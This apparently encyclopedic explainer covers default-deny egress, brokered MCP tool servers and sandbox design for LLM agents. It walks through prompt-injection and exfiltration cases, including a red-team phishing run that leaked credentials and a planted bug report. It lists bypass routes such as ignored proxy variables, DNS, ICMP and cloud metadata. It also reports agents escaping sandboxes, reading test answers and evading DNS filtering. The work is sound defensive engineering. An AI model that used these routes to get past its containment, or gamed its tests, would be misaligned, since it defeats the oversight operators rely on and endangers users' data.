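# Default-deny network egress and brokered tool servers for LLM agents

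## Agents, tool servers and outbound connections

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's text output causes actions such as editing a file, running a test, querying a database or fetching a web page. An agent with network access can send data to outsiders or change things on other people's systems, because someone deceived or misused it or because it made a mistake. Default-deny egress with brokered tool servers is designed to limit the damage. Egress is network traffic that leaves the environment in which the agent or one of its tools runs. Under a default-deny rule, the agent can reach only what a policy permits. A broker outside the agent's control carries the permitted traffic, and a gateway does the same for calls to tool servers, the programs that offer the agent tools.

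### The agent loop and prompt injection

In an agent loop, a program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool, giving the tool's name and some arguments. The program runs the tool, appends the result to the earlier text, and sends all of it back to the model. It repeats this until the model returns a final answer. Ordinary software opens any files and network connections on the model's behalf, and that software can reject the model's requests.

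The model's context is a single growing sequence of text that holds the user's words, tool descriptions, error messages and whatever the agent has fetched. The model cannot reliably tell the instructions it should follow from the material it should only read. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the context that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker does not need access to the agent and can plant the text in a file that the agent will open later. *How we contain Claude across products*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and still loads a README containing an attacker's instructions to show that auditing a connector does not check the data it loads.

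Attackers often aim for exfiltration, the unauthorized transfer of data to someone outside. In February 2026, during an internal red-team exercise (a staged attack on its own staff and systems) at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a friendly request to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs.

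That figure is surprising given Anthropic's reported results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Claude Opus 4.7 (no longer Anthropic's newest model) gave in to about 0.1% of single injection attempts, and to 5–6% when attackers could adapt over 100 tries. The difference is probably partly due to where the text came from. In the red-team exercise, the employee pasted in the attacker's words as a task, so Claude was following its user, as it is trained to do. Anthropic says that a classifier had nothing anomalous to catch, and that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

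### Three sources of risk

Injection is only one way for an agent to do harm. Anthropic sorts the risks by where they come from:

- **User misuse.** A user directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. Running a destructive command without understanding it belongs here, and so does asking the agent to get around an annoying check.
- **Model misbehaviour.** The agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic has watched Claude models escape a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) in order to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.
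- **Outside attackers.** Someone reaches the agent through its tools, files or network access. Prompt injection belongs here, along with conventional attacks on the software around the model.

Anthropic doubts that the second risk will necessarily fade as models improve, because more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. The three risks also overlap. In the credentials exercise, an outsider wrote the instructions, a careless user delivered them and the model carried them out, so the result could fit any of the three categories. This overlap hardly matters for a network control, which blocks a forbidden connection no matter who prompted it. Similarly, credentials kept out of the sandbox can't be leaked from it, whichever risk is involved.

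### The Model Context Protocol

Agents increasingly get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format between AI applications and the programs that offer them tools. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation, in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. Developers now download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement of Model Context Protocol (2026).

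Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Code. It holds the conversation, passes text to and from the model, and controls which connections are allowed. One or more clients run inside the host, and each connects to exactly one server. The server provides tools, which may give access to a folder of files, a database or a company's web service.

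By design, a server should receive only the context it needs and should not see into other servers. This separation applies to the connections but not to the model, because the host puts the results from every server into the same context. Text from one server can therefore influence the model's calls to another. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions were enough to make the application leak the user's messages.

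Two messages do most of the work. With `tools/list` the client asks a server what it offers, and the server returns, for each tool, a name, a description in plain language and a schema for the arguments. The host shows these to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call`. A call that reads one entry from an issue tracker, the system in which a software team records bugs and requests, could look like this:

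```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_issue",
    "arguments": { "number": 412 }
  }
}
```

The format is JSON-RPC, a convention for asking another program to run a named procedure. (A real request also carries a `_meta` block with the protocol version and the client's capabilities.) The server replies under the same `id` with the text of the issue, and the host appends that text to the context. The request contains the tool name and its arguments, but has no field for why the model chose the call or whose words led to it. A program that inspects calls in transit therefore has to assess them without that information.

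Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls MCP tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. Whoever builds the host decides what form any approval takes.

#### Local and remote servers

MCP messages have the same meaning over any transport, but the two standard transports differ a good deal for a defender. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) covers local servers. The client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine, writes one message per line to its standard input, and reads the replies from its standard output. These messages don't cross the network, so a network proxy cannot observe them. However, the server is still an ordinary program and can open its own network connections unless something confines it.

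A remote server runs on another machine. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), it has a single web address, and the client sends every message there as a separate HTTP POST, the kind of web request that submits data. A server on the user's own machine can also use HTTP, but should then accept connections only from that machine. Anthropic regards the difference between local and remote servers as larger than it seems. A company can read a local server's code and keep it at a fixed version, whereas the operator of a remote server can change the server's behaviour at any time after the company has approved it.

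#### The specification of July 2026

The current MCP specification is dated 28 July 2026, and it changed the protocol more than any earlier revision. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of protocol-level sessions first. In the previous version, from November 2025, a client opened with a handshake, and a remote server could then issue a session identifier for the client to repeat on every later request. The July version also drops the handshake. Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer it. A server that must remember something between calls, such as an open database transaction, returns an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Over HTTP, requests also repeat the method and tool name in their headers for gateways to use.

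The revision also makes part of the older security advice out of date. In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA warns that MCP reverses the usual client-server pattern by letting servers make requests of clients. Servers can no longer start such requests. A server that needs a confirmation or a missing detail now requests it in its reply to a call, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. But old servers will stay in use for some time, and the specification describes how clients that support both versions fall back to the old handshake.

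### The path of a web request

Calls to remote tool servers, calls to the model and downloads of software packages all go out as web requests. How much a broker can control them depends on which parts of a request it can read.

Suppose a program downloads a package from `packages.example` over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP. It first asks the domain name system (DNS), often in plain text, for the numeric address of that name, then opens a connection to the address. Next, the two ends perform a TLS handshake to agree on encryption keys, and the server proves its identity with a certificate. The first handshake message normally includes the server's name in readable form, so that a machine hosting many sites can choose the right certificate. After the handshake, the program sends the encrypted HTTP request, which contains a method such as GET or POST, a path, headers (including any credentials)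 and sometimes a body.

A forward proxy is a server that makes outbound connections for its clients, which changes how a connection starts. The program connects to the proxy and sends a CONNECT request, which contains little more than a host and a port. The proxy looks up the address, opens the connection and from then on will "blindly forward data in both directions", in the words of *CONNECT request method* on MDN, a reference site for web developers. With an inspecting proxy, the program's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which uses a certificate that the administrator has told the program to trust and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server.

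| Step | What a relaying proxy can read | What an inspecting proxy can read |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The host and port in the CONNECT request; it does the lookup itself | The same |
| Connection | The server's numeric address | The same |
| TLS handshake | The server name, unless the client encrypts it | The whole handshake, as one of its two ends |
| HTTP request and reply | The number, direction and timing of encrypted bytes | Method, path, headers and body |

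The last row matters most for exfiltration. To a relaying proxy, a download from a host and an upload to the same host differ only in how many bytes go each way. The proxy cannot identify the account that receives an upload. Anthropic needed to distinguish accounts in traffic from Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, to its own API, so it added an inspecting proxy that allows only requests carrying the session's own token. However, an inspecting proxy handles every password and document unencrypted, which makes it a valuable target itself.

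The server name in the handshake is also becoming a weaker signal. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, an IETF standard published in March 2026, lets clients encrypt it. A device that only observes traffic must then rely on clues such as IP addresses and plain-text DNS queries, which Rescorla identified as leaks in an early draft of the standard. A relaying proxy still gets the name from the CONNECT request, but it can no longer check it against the encrypted name in the handshake.

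A CONNECT tunnel can carry remote logins and file transfers as well as web pages, so MDN advises operators to restrict the ports and destinations. HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, runs over UDP, and *Templated CONNECT-TCP* (IETF, 2025) explains that the CONNECT method cannot carry it. An HTTP/3 request either fails or bypasses the proxy, depending on whether the network allows outbound UDP.

### A coding agent with two ways out

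Suppose a company uses a coding agent to fix bugs in its product. The agent needs access to four services. It cannot run without the model's API, and it downloads software libraries from a package registry. It reads and updates bug reports through a remote tool server for the issue tracker. It also looks up customer records through a local tool server for the customer database, because some bugs appear only with particular customers' data.

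Outsiders can file issues. One of them files an issue that describes a plausible bug and also contains planted instructions to collect customer records and send them out. The agent calls `get_issue`, and the instructions enter its context as part of the result. If the model follows them, its next call goes to the customer database, which is a call it makes on many honest days too. The records are now in the context, and they have two ways out:

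```text
coding agent
 |
 |-- 1. direct network traffic --> model API
 |                             --> package registry
 |                             --> any other host, the attacker's included
 |
 |-- 2. tool calls --> local tool server --> customer database
                   --> remote tool server --> issue tracker,


where outsiders can read
```

On the first route, the agent writes and runs a few lines of code that open a connection to the attacker's machine. On the second, the agent uses the issue tracker's tool to post the records in a comment, without opening a new connection, and the attacker reads them on the public page.

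The routes overlap on the network, because a call to the remote tool server is itself a web request, but stopping them requires different information. A connection to an unknown host can be blocked by checking its destination alone. The comment goes to a host that the agent needs for its work, so a check has to examine which tool is being called, on which issue and with what text. The NSA describes a similar real case involving the MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub. Users gave its tools blanket access to act for them, and malicious or compromised tools could then read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. Both steps took place on GitHub, which few companies could keep off a coding agent's list of permitted destinations.

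## What default-deny means and the case for it

Under default-deny, a broker refuses every connection or call unless its policy permits it. The permitted destinations or actions make up the allowlist. For the coding agent's direct traffic, the allowlist would contain the model API and the package registry. If the planted instructions make the agent try to connect to the attacker's machine, the broker refuses because that machine isn't on the allowlist, even if nobody knew about the attacker in advance.

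*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls default-deny "fail-safe defaults" and credits E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* quotes the paper's wording: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder held that a cautious designer must justify allowing each access, rather than look for reasons to refuse it.

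Administrators can forget entries on either kind of list, but omissions from an allowlist are easier to notice. If the package registry is missing from an allowlist, the next download fails and somebody complains, whereas a malicious host missing from a blocklist causes no visible failure.

### Blocklists, permission prompts and disconnection

Default-deny is easy to confuse with three other controls. The clearest difference is in what happens to a request that nobody has thought about.

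| Control | A request that matches no entry | An empty list |
|---|---|---|
| Default-deny with an allowlist | The broker refuses it | Nothing gets out |
| Blocklist | The broker lets it through | Everything gets out |
| Permission prompt | A person decides | A person decides every time |
| Full disconnection | No route exists | There is no list |

A blocklist is useful against dangers that someone can identify in advance. The documentation for Docker's agent sandboxes has an example that allows internet access but blocks private address ranges. This keeps an agent away from a company's internal systems, but the agent can still reach an attacker's public server. Another example blocks everything except a few package repositories. Docker calls that one a "denylist policy", although "denylist" usually means blocklist, so a setting's name is a poor guide to how it treats unlisted hosts.

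A permission prompt holds a request until the user responds, and in the meantime it has the same effect as default-deny. But under default-deny an administrator widens the agent's access by editing the policy before the task starts, while a prompt leaves that decision to the user in the middle of the task, often on the basis of a command that an attacker may have influenced. According to Anthropic, a privileged process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command, and a persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can get a command run without it. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no component had the authority to grant an exception.

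Full disconnection removes the network route. A default-deny policy with an empty allowlist should have the same effect as long as the broker works, but an administrator can later add entries. An agent that uses a model hosted elsewhere can't be fully disconnected, because something has to carry its calls to the model, but the code it runs can be. Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside, mainly because Cowork had been unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. The virtual machine still restricts the code's access to files and the network.

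All of these definitions cover only the requests that reach the control. Whether every request does so is a separate property, complete mediation.

### An empty allowlist that left the network open

By definition, an empty allowlist permits nothing, but in late 2025 Claude Code's sandbox allowed network requests when the list was empty. The fault was in sandbox-runtime, an Anthropic library that restricts a program's access to files and the network. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in its database of software flaws, reports that the library did not properly enforce the network sandbox if the policy listed no allowed domains, so code inside the sandbox could make requests outside it.

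The security researcher Aonan Guan explains the cause in *allowedDomains*. The library checked whether the list contained any domains to decide both whether to start the filtering proxy and whether to restrict the network at all. With an empty list, a proxy had nothing to filter, so leaving it off made sense, but the same check also turned off the restriction. According to Anthropic's documentation, an empty list meant no network access. When Guan set one in Claude Code, he could still send data to outside servers and scan the internal network.

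The fix separated the two decisions. GitHub user bendrucker had raised the issue on 18 November 2025, and Guan reported it independently three days later. Anthropic patched the library on 24 November and Claude Code on 26 November. Guan complained that users of the affected setting got no notice, either while the sandbox was off or afterwards, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*.

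This case counts against the claim that mistakes in an allowlist are soon noticed. The mistake allowed too much, so no download failed and nobody had reason to complain. It affected the users who had chosen the strictest setting. Anyone who relies on default-deny should therefore test it with a connection that ought to fail. Guan ran such a test on two versions of Claude Code and found that version 2.0.54 allowed the connection and version 2.0.55 blocked it.

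The official severity scores are low. GitLab gives 2.3 out of 10, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 1.8 under a newer version of the scoring system. Guan thinks his flaw should have scored higher, and for agents he is probably right. GitLab's score is based on an attacker who already has local access and high privileges, but an agent can run harmful code because of a sentence in a bug report, and the person who wrote it needs no access to the machine.

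Some products leave the network open by design when the allowlist is empty. Blaxel, which provides sandboxes for agents, documents that its proxy first blocks anything on the forbidden list. If the allowed list has entries, the proxy then blocks requests that match none of them. It permits whatever remains. htekdev's *Network Sandboxing*, the documentation of a small project, calls this behaviour "default-allow" and explains that it is kept so that an upgrade doesn't break older setups. Anthropic's library also allowed all traffic when the setting was missing, which Guan lists as the expected behaviour. So a product can have an allowlist without being default-deny, and a buyer needs to know what it does when the list is empty and when it is missing.

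### Why the limit belongs outside the model

Default-deny is a way to limit the damage an agent could do if it fails. Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that failure could do. Training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage has grown because people give agents more access as the agents become more useful. Anthropic writes that by May 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

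The case for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model cannot reliably separate instructions from data.
2. Defences that work by probability miss some attacks, and attackers can retry.
3. People who approve an agent's actions pay less attention as the requests pile up.
4. Therefore something outside the model has to limit what the agent can reach.

#### Instructions and data

The first premise is only that models sometimes fail to recognise a planted instruction, even if they usually succeed. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, gives an example much like the bug report in the coding-agent case. A user asks Codex to fix an issue that contains instructions to run a short script and report the output. The script also sends the latest commit message (a developer's note on a change to the code) to an outside server. Requests to reproduce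 a bug are an ordinary part of bug reports, so this one is hard to reject on its wording alone. The example illustrates the premise but doesn't show how often models follow such requests.

Planted text can also end up by accident in places that agents read. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack chat to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a marker string to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

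#### Probability and repeated attempts

The best numbers for the second premise are the Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones. It is tempting to calculate the second number from the first. If every attempt had the same 0.1% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be:

```text
1 - (1 - 0.001)^100 = 0.095, or about 9.5%
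```

The measured figure is lower than the formula's, even though the attackers could adapt. The two can differ because the formula assumes that every target is equally weak and that a failed attempt carries no information about the next one. More plausibly, a model resists some attacks almost every time and is weak against others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times on a hard case will probably fail again.

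An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 7.5% of test cases are weak, with a 1.33% chance of success per attempt, and that the rest are immune. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 independent attempts on each case, the attacker has succeeded in only about 5.5% of cases. Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their success rate. The two published figures are not enough to separate these effects or to support an extrapolation to 1,000 attempts.

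Real attackers may succeed more or less often than the benchmark's. An attacker who files a bug report might never learn how the agent reacted, which makes it hard to improve the next attempt. But filing another report takes almost no effort, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. For an agent that reads outsiders' text every day, even a small failure rate is a reason to consider what happens after a failure.

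A second model that checks the first has the same weakness. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to approve commands for the user. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent oversteps without any attacker involved. That miss rate can't be compared directly with the injection figures because it measures different behaviour, but it is high enough that Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

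#### Human approval

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic thought this reasonable for developers, who can usually tell what a command will do. Anthropic says approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and its usage data showed users approved roughly 93% of the prompts.

The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all the requests if nearly all were harmless. The share of harmful requests that users approve would be a better measure, but Anthropic doesn't report it. It does report that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users and interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. That may be a sensible use of their attention,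 but it depends on noticing trouble in time. Anthropic expects that to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once.

Asking for approval does little to protect people who can't read shell commands. Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic concluded that its users needed a boundary that is always on because they could not be expected to judge exceptions.

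A permission prompt can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer opened someone else's repository to review a change. Claude Code read the repository's settings file at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, and ran a command an attacker had put there. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such settings.

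Anthropic's first remedy for approval fatigue was the sandbox. Inside it, the agent can read files and write within its workspace, but it has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. This doesn't show that users judge the remaining prompts any better, though that seems likely if fatigue was the problem. The drop is evidence against the common assumption that a stricter boundary makes an agent more tiresome to use. Because the boundary removes the need for most approvals, the agent can work longer without interruption. Anthropic also provides a ready-made container so that Claude Code can run unattended.

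#### What follows from the premises

The phishing exercise is the best single case for the conclusion, because neither kind of supervision could do much to stop the attack. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have followed a prompt from its own user, and a permission prompt would have gone to the same employee who had pasted in the malicious one. The 24 successes in 25 attempts come from repeated runs of one prompt, so they show how reliably that prompt worked once pasted in, not how often employees fall for phishing. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment, namely network controls and file restrictions, could have stopped the leak.

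Still, the argument needs a fourth premise, that the boundary is more dependable than the models and users it backs up. The first three show only that models and users will sometimes fail, and a boundary outside the model can fail too, as the empty allowlist did.

Anthropic's experience supports this for isolation software. Across its products, the hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines), system-call filters and container runtimes held up. The parts that broke were ones Anthropic had built around them, including its allowlist proxy. This is one company's account of its own products, but the pattern makes sense, since attackers have had many years to find the flaws in widely used isolation software.

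Perhaps the better reason is that the two kinds of control fail differently. A working broker refuses an unlisted host on the hundredth attempt exactly as it did on the first, however persuasive the text that led to the request. When someone finds a bug in the broker, a developer can fix it and test the fix, as happened within days for the empty allowlist. No equivalent patch makes a model immune to persuasion. This is a case for adding a boundary, but the model still needs its own defences, because the broker can't help when the agent posts customer records to a permitted issue tracker.

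### Agents that need the web

One objection to default-deny is that an agent without web access isn't much use. A coding agent has to download libraries, read documentation and look up error messages. If an administrator allowlists every site that might help, the list soon restricts very little.

Codex cloud deals with much of this by limiting when a task has internet access. Setup scripts run first, with full access, and can install the libraries that the project needs. The agent then starts with internet access off by default. A library's README may contain planted instructions, and the model may follow them, but the agent reads them after the connection has closed, so the code it runs has no open connection on which to send anything out.

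The setup phase is not default-deny, however. A malicious package can run its own code during installation, while the network is open, without having to fool a model. It makes sense to keep secrets out of the environment until setup has finished, and to restrict the setup scripts to the package registry where possible. The arrangement is also inconvenient when the agent needs another library partway through, because someone then has to change the setup and start again, or open an exception.

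In the coding-agent example, splitting the work into two phases would remove the package registry from the agent's allowlist during the task. The agent would still need the model API, the issue tracker and the customer database, so those routes would stay open.

Cached search covers some of what remains. The agent sends a query to a search service and receives copies of pages that the service stored earlier. It never connects to the sites, so an attacker who controls one of them doesn't receive the agent's requests. The search provider does receive the query, so it has to be trustworthy, and a stored page can carry a prompt injection as easily as a live one. Stored copies also go out of date, which matters for a new library release but hardly at all for a language manual.

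For the rest, an administrator can open narrow exceptions. Codex lets its users permit particular domains and limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods meant for reading. The method limit would stop the upload in OpenAI's own example, which uses POST, but the address in a GET request can still carry data. OpenAI also offers a preset list of about 70 domains that developers commonly need. The list is narrow compared with the whole web, but it includes `github.com` and `google.com`, where outsiders can have their own accounts.

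Exceptions take work to get right. OpenAI warns of "some trial and error" in finding the right domains. Docker notes that its example for package repositories would cut a coding agent off from its own model unless the administrator also lists the model provider's hosts. These failures are inconvenient but visible, and an administrator can correct them one entry at a time.

None of this helps much with an agent that has to follow links wherever they lead. Its operator can't list the destinations in advance, and stored pages won't do if the task depends on live ones. The operator can withhold private data and credentials so that the agent has little to leak, but the agent can still submit forms or exploit flaws on other people's sites. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic decided in October 2026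 to restrict live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

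## Making the broker the only way out

If the coding agent's code can open a connection that bypasses the broker, the allowlist has no effect on that connection. Complete mediation prevents this by leaving no route around the policy check. Saltzer and Schroeder state the principle as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

Three years earlier, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, had set out what the checking component must be like. Anderson called it a reference monitor and gave it three requirements:

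1. The system always invokes it, so no access can happen without it.
2. It resists tampering, so the programs it controls can't change it or its rules.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. Otherwise nobody can tell whether it meets the other two requirements.

An egress broker is meant to be a reference monitor for the network. Tampering is a particular concern because an agent can write and run code.

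### Why proxy variables are not enough

The easiest way to send an agent's traffic through a broker is to set environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` to the broker's address. Many programs read these variables, including curl, npm and git over HTTPS, but nothing forces a program to do so. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* (simedw) shows that a few lines of Python can ignore them and connect straight to an outside server.

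Proxy variables therefore fail the first requirement, because programs can ignore them and bypass the broker. They also fail the second, because any command the agent runs can unset them. Even without an attacker, an agent might bypass the broker in ordinary work, because plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore the variables, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code.

The variables are still worth setting once the network blocks everything else, because ordinary software uses them to find the broker. Willison, in *httpjail*, describes an experimental tool that sets them for "well-behaving software". On Linux, it also adds firewall rules that deny other network access, so a program that ignores the variables fails to connect.

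### Closing the direct routes

The first step is to remove the sandbox's route to the outside. On Linux, Anthropic's Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a separate network namespace, a private copy of the operating system's network setup with no connection to the real network. The proxy runs outside the sandbox on the same machine, and a relay carries traffic to it. On macOS, the operating system blocks connections other than the one to the proxy. A virtual machine also works if its only network link leads to the broker.

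Docker's "internal" network has no route out, so it can make a proxy almost the only way out of a container. simedw connects the agent's container to such a network and the proxy to both that network and an ordinary one. Docker still answers name lookups, and the agent can still reach every port the proxy's container exposes and anything else that someone later attaches to the network. It may also be able to reach services on the host machine.

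The second step is a firewall that allows traffic only to the broker. In simedw's production setup, the rules drop all UDP and ICMP traffic (ICMP is the protocol behind `ping`) and accept new TCP connections only to the proxy's address and port. Another rule covers packets addressed to the host itself, because Linux filters those separately from packets the host forwards to other machines.

*I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, by a developer at the software consultancy INNOQ, describes a virtual machine whose own firewall drops outgoing traffic by default. The rules apply to packets that the virtual machine itself sends. But packets from containers inside it normally take the forwarding path, so an agent that can start containers may be able to bypass the rules.

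The broker and firewall have to deal with these routes between them:

| Route | Why a simple setup misses it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to a numeric address | There is no name lookup to filter | The firewall admits only the broker, and the broker refuses unlisted addresses |
| IPv6 | Some firewall rules cover only IPv4 | Disable IPv6, or use rules that cover both |
| UDP, including HTTP/3 | An ordinary CONNECT proxy doesn't carry it | The firewall drops it |
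| ICMP | It needs no TCP or UDP port, but can carry data | The firewall drops it |
| Host and local network | Traffic may never use the outside route | A separate rule for the host, and a broker that refuses private addresses |
| Cloud metadata service | It has a local address that any program on the machine may be able to reach | The firewall blocks it, and the broker refuses names that resolve to it |

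The metadata service needs special care because it can supply credentials. On Amazon's cloud, a program on a virtual machine can request temporary credentials for the machine's role. simedw notes that if the role has broad permissions, that one request can lead to control of the whole cloud account.

### Keeping the boundary in force

Anyone who gains root access inside a virtual machine can change the firewall rules there. INNOQ says only root should be able to change the rules and the service that loads them. simedw's design assumes that the sandbox can't modify the host's firewall. According to Anthropic, two of the six main isolation mechanisms for Claude Cowork's virtual machine would still work if the agent gained root access inside it.

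Anthropic warns that without filesystem isolation as well, a compromised agent could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access. For example, a command that could edit Claude Code's settings might grant itself permissions or add a tool server that runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore blocks writes to those settings, even inside the project folder.

A strong boundary is no use when it isn't running. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and Anthropic lists several other gaps in its coverage:

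- It covers shell commands, but not the built-in web tools or local tool servers.
- If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, unless someone has set `failIfUnavailable`.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, subject to the usual permission rules. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents this.

In the coding-agent example, the local tool server for the customer database would therefore run with the user's full access. Anthropic's remedy is to run the entire Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program.

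Codex can be misconfigured in a similar way. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes one setting that gives commands network access and another that turns on the filtering proxy. Both are off by default, which is safe, but if a user turns on only network access, commands can connect directly to any destination.

Firewall rules also have to survive a restart. INNOQ's developer found that the rules disappeared after a reboot, and wrote a service to reload them and show a flashing warning if loading failed. A colleague suggested taking the network offline on failure, so that the system would fail closed, refusing requests it couldn't check. The first attempt at this made the virtual machine unusable because the developer's own shell connected to it over the network.

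A sandbox that starts with no outside route largely avoids this problem. If the step that connects it to the broker fails, the agent has too little access rather than too much.

### Controlling name lookups

A sandbox that can look up domain names can leak data without connecting to an attacker's server. The name in a query can contain data, and a company's DNS resolver forwards queries it can't answer to the domain's name server. If an attacker owns the domain, the attacker receives the query.

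INNOQ's setup leaves this route open, as its developer acknowledges. Its rules allow all traffic to port 53, the usual DNS port, on any machine. The developer suggests limiting this traffic to particular addresses, which would stop direct contact with an attacker's server on that port. Data could still leak through DNS lookups, because an approved resolver would forward the queries. httpjail also permits DNS by default, according to Willison.

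simedw removes DNS from the sandbox altogether. A local file gives the agent the proxy's address, and the proxy looks up every other name after checking it against the allowlist. This has a small compatibility cost, since some clients need a setting that tells them not to resolve names themselves. Filtering the queries instead leaves a more complicated boundary to get right. In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past DNS filtering and queried an outside chatbot.

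When the broker does the lookup, it can also check the resulting address. This matters because a permitted name might resolve to the metadata service or an internal system. But whoever controls the name's DNS records can return a harmless address for the check and a different one for the connection, an attack called DNS rebinding. The broker can prevent this by connecting to the address it checked, which is known as pinning.

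The three products differ in how strict they are:

- simedw's proxy refuses a name if any of its addresses is private, local or otherwise not publicly routable. It then pins the connection.
- Codex also blocks names that resolve to non-public addresses, and blocks lookups that fail or time out. OpenAI calls its protection against rebinding "best-effort" because it doesn't pin addresses, and advises users who face hostile DNS to enforce egress at a lower layer too.
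- Claude Code's proxy refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, including the metadata service. It allows a permitted name to resolve to a company's private network. Anthropic added this check in version 2.1.284, and the proxy skips it when a corporate proxy does the lookup.

Claude Code's exception for private networks is reasonable if the company's issue tracker is on one. But it would also let an attacker who controls a permitted name's DNS records point that name at other internal systems. A company that needs the exception can limit it to the tracker's address.

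### Why address rules fit named services poorly

A firewall that lets the agent reach only the broker needs to allow just one address. Some designs instead let the agent connect directly to permitted services and keep the allowlist in the firewall, which is hard to do with numeric addresses. INNOQ's developer rejected approving each address by hand, partly because there was no way to tell which site it belonged to. Service providers also change their addresses, and many unrelated sites can share one, so an address rule may block a permitted service or admit a forbidden site.

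Name-aware rules solve the maintenance problem. An administrator enters a name such as `packages.example`. The network software reads the agent's DNS replies and temporarily permits the addresses returned for that name, so the rule keeps working when the service's address changes.

The firewall still ultimately filters by address, so if the package registry shares an address with another site, the agent may be able to reach that site too. A broker receives the requested name with each connection, so it can refuse the other site's name even if the addresses match.

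### A Kubernetes design and its limits

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) uses name-aware rules in a design for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. The paper describes seven technical layers and assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. The fourth layer, which covers the network, is a good example of complete mediation on a larger system.

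The agents and their code sandboxes start with all network traffic blocked in both directions. A rule then lets an agent reach the cluster's DNS service, the tool gateway and one named model service. The agent cannot reach the Kubernetes API server, which accepts changes to the cluster, so it can make changes only through the tool servers behind the gateway. Code sandboxes normally have no outside access. If a task needs the internet, its traffic should go through a proxy that inspects it and require a person's approval.

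In the coding-agent example, the model API would be the one named service, and calls to the issue tracker would go through the gateway. The sample rule doesn't include the package registry, but an operator could add its name or send downloads through the inspecting proxy.

The sample rule also permits DNS queries for any name, so an agent that can connect only to the gateway and the model could still leak data through lookups. Podala Narasimha lists leaks through the model service among the remaining risks, but not leaks through DNS. The operator could limit lookups to the names the agent needs. The paper's claim that code sandboxes can't send data out holds only if they have no access to DNS either.

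The three major cloud providers support the design to different degrees, Podala Narasimha reports:

| Service | Name-aware egress rules | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon EKS | Not in its own network plugin | The operator must install Cilium (separate network software) or force traffic through a proxy |
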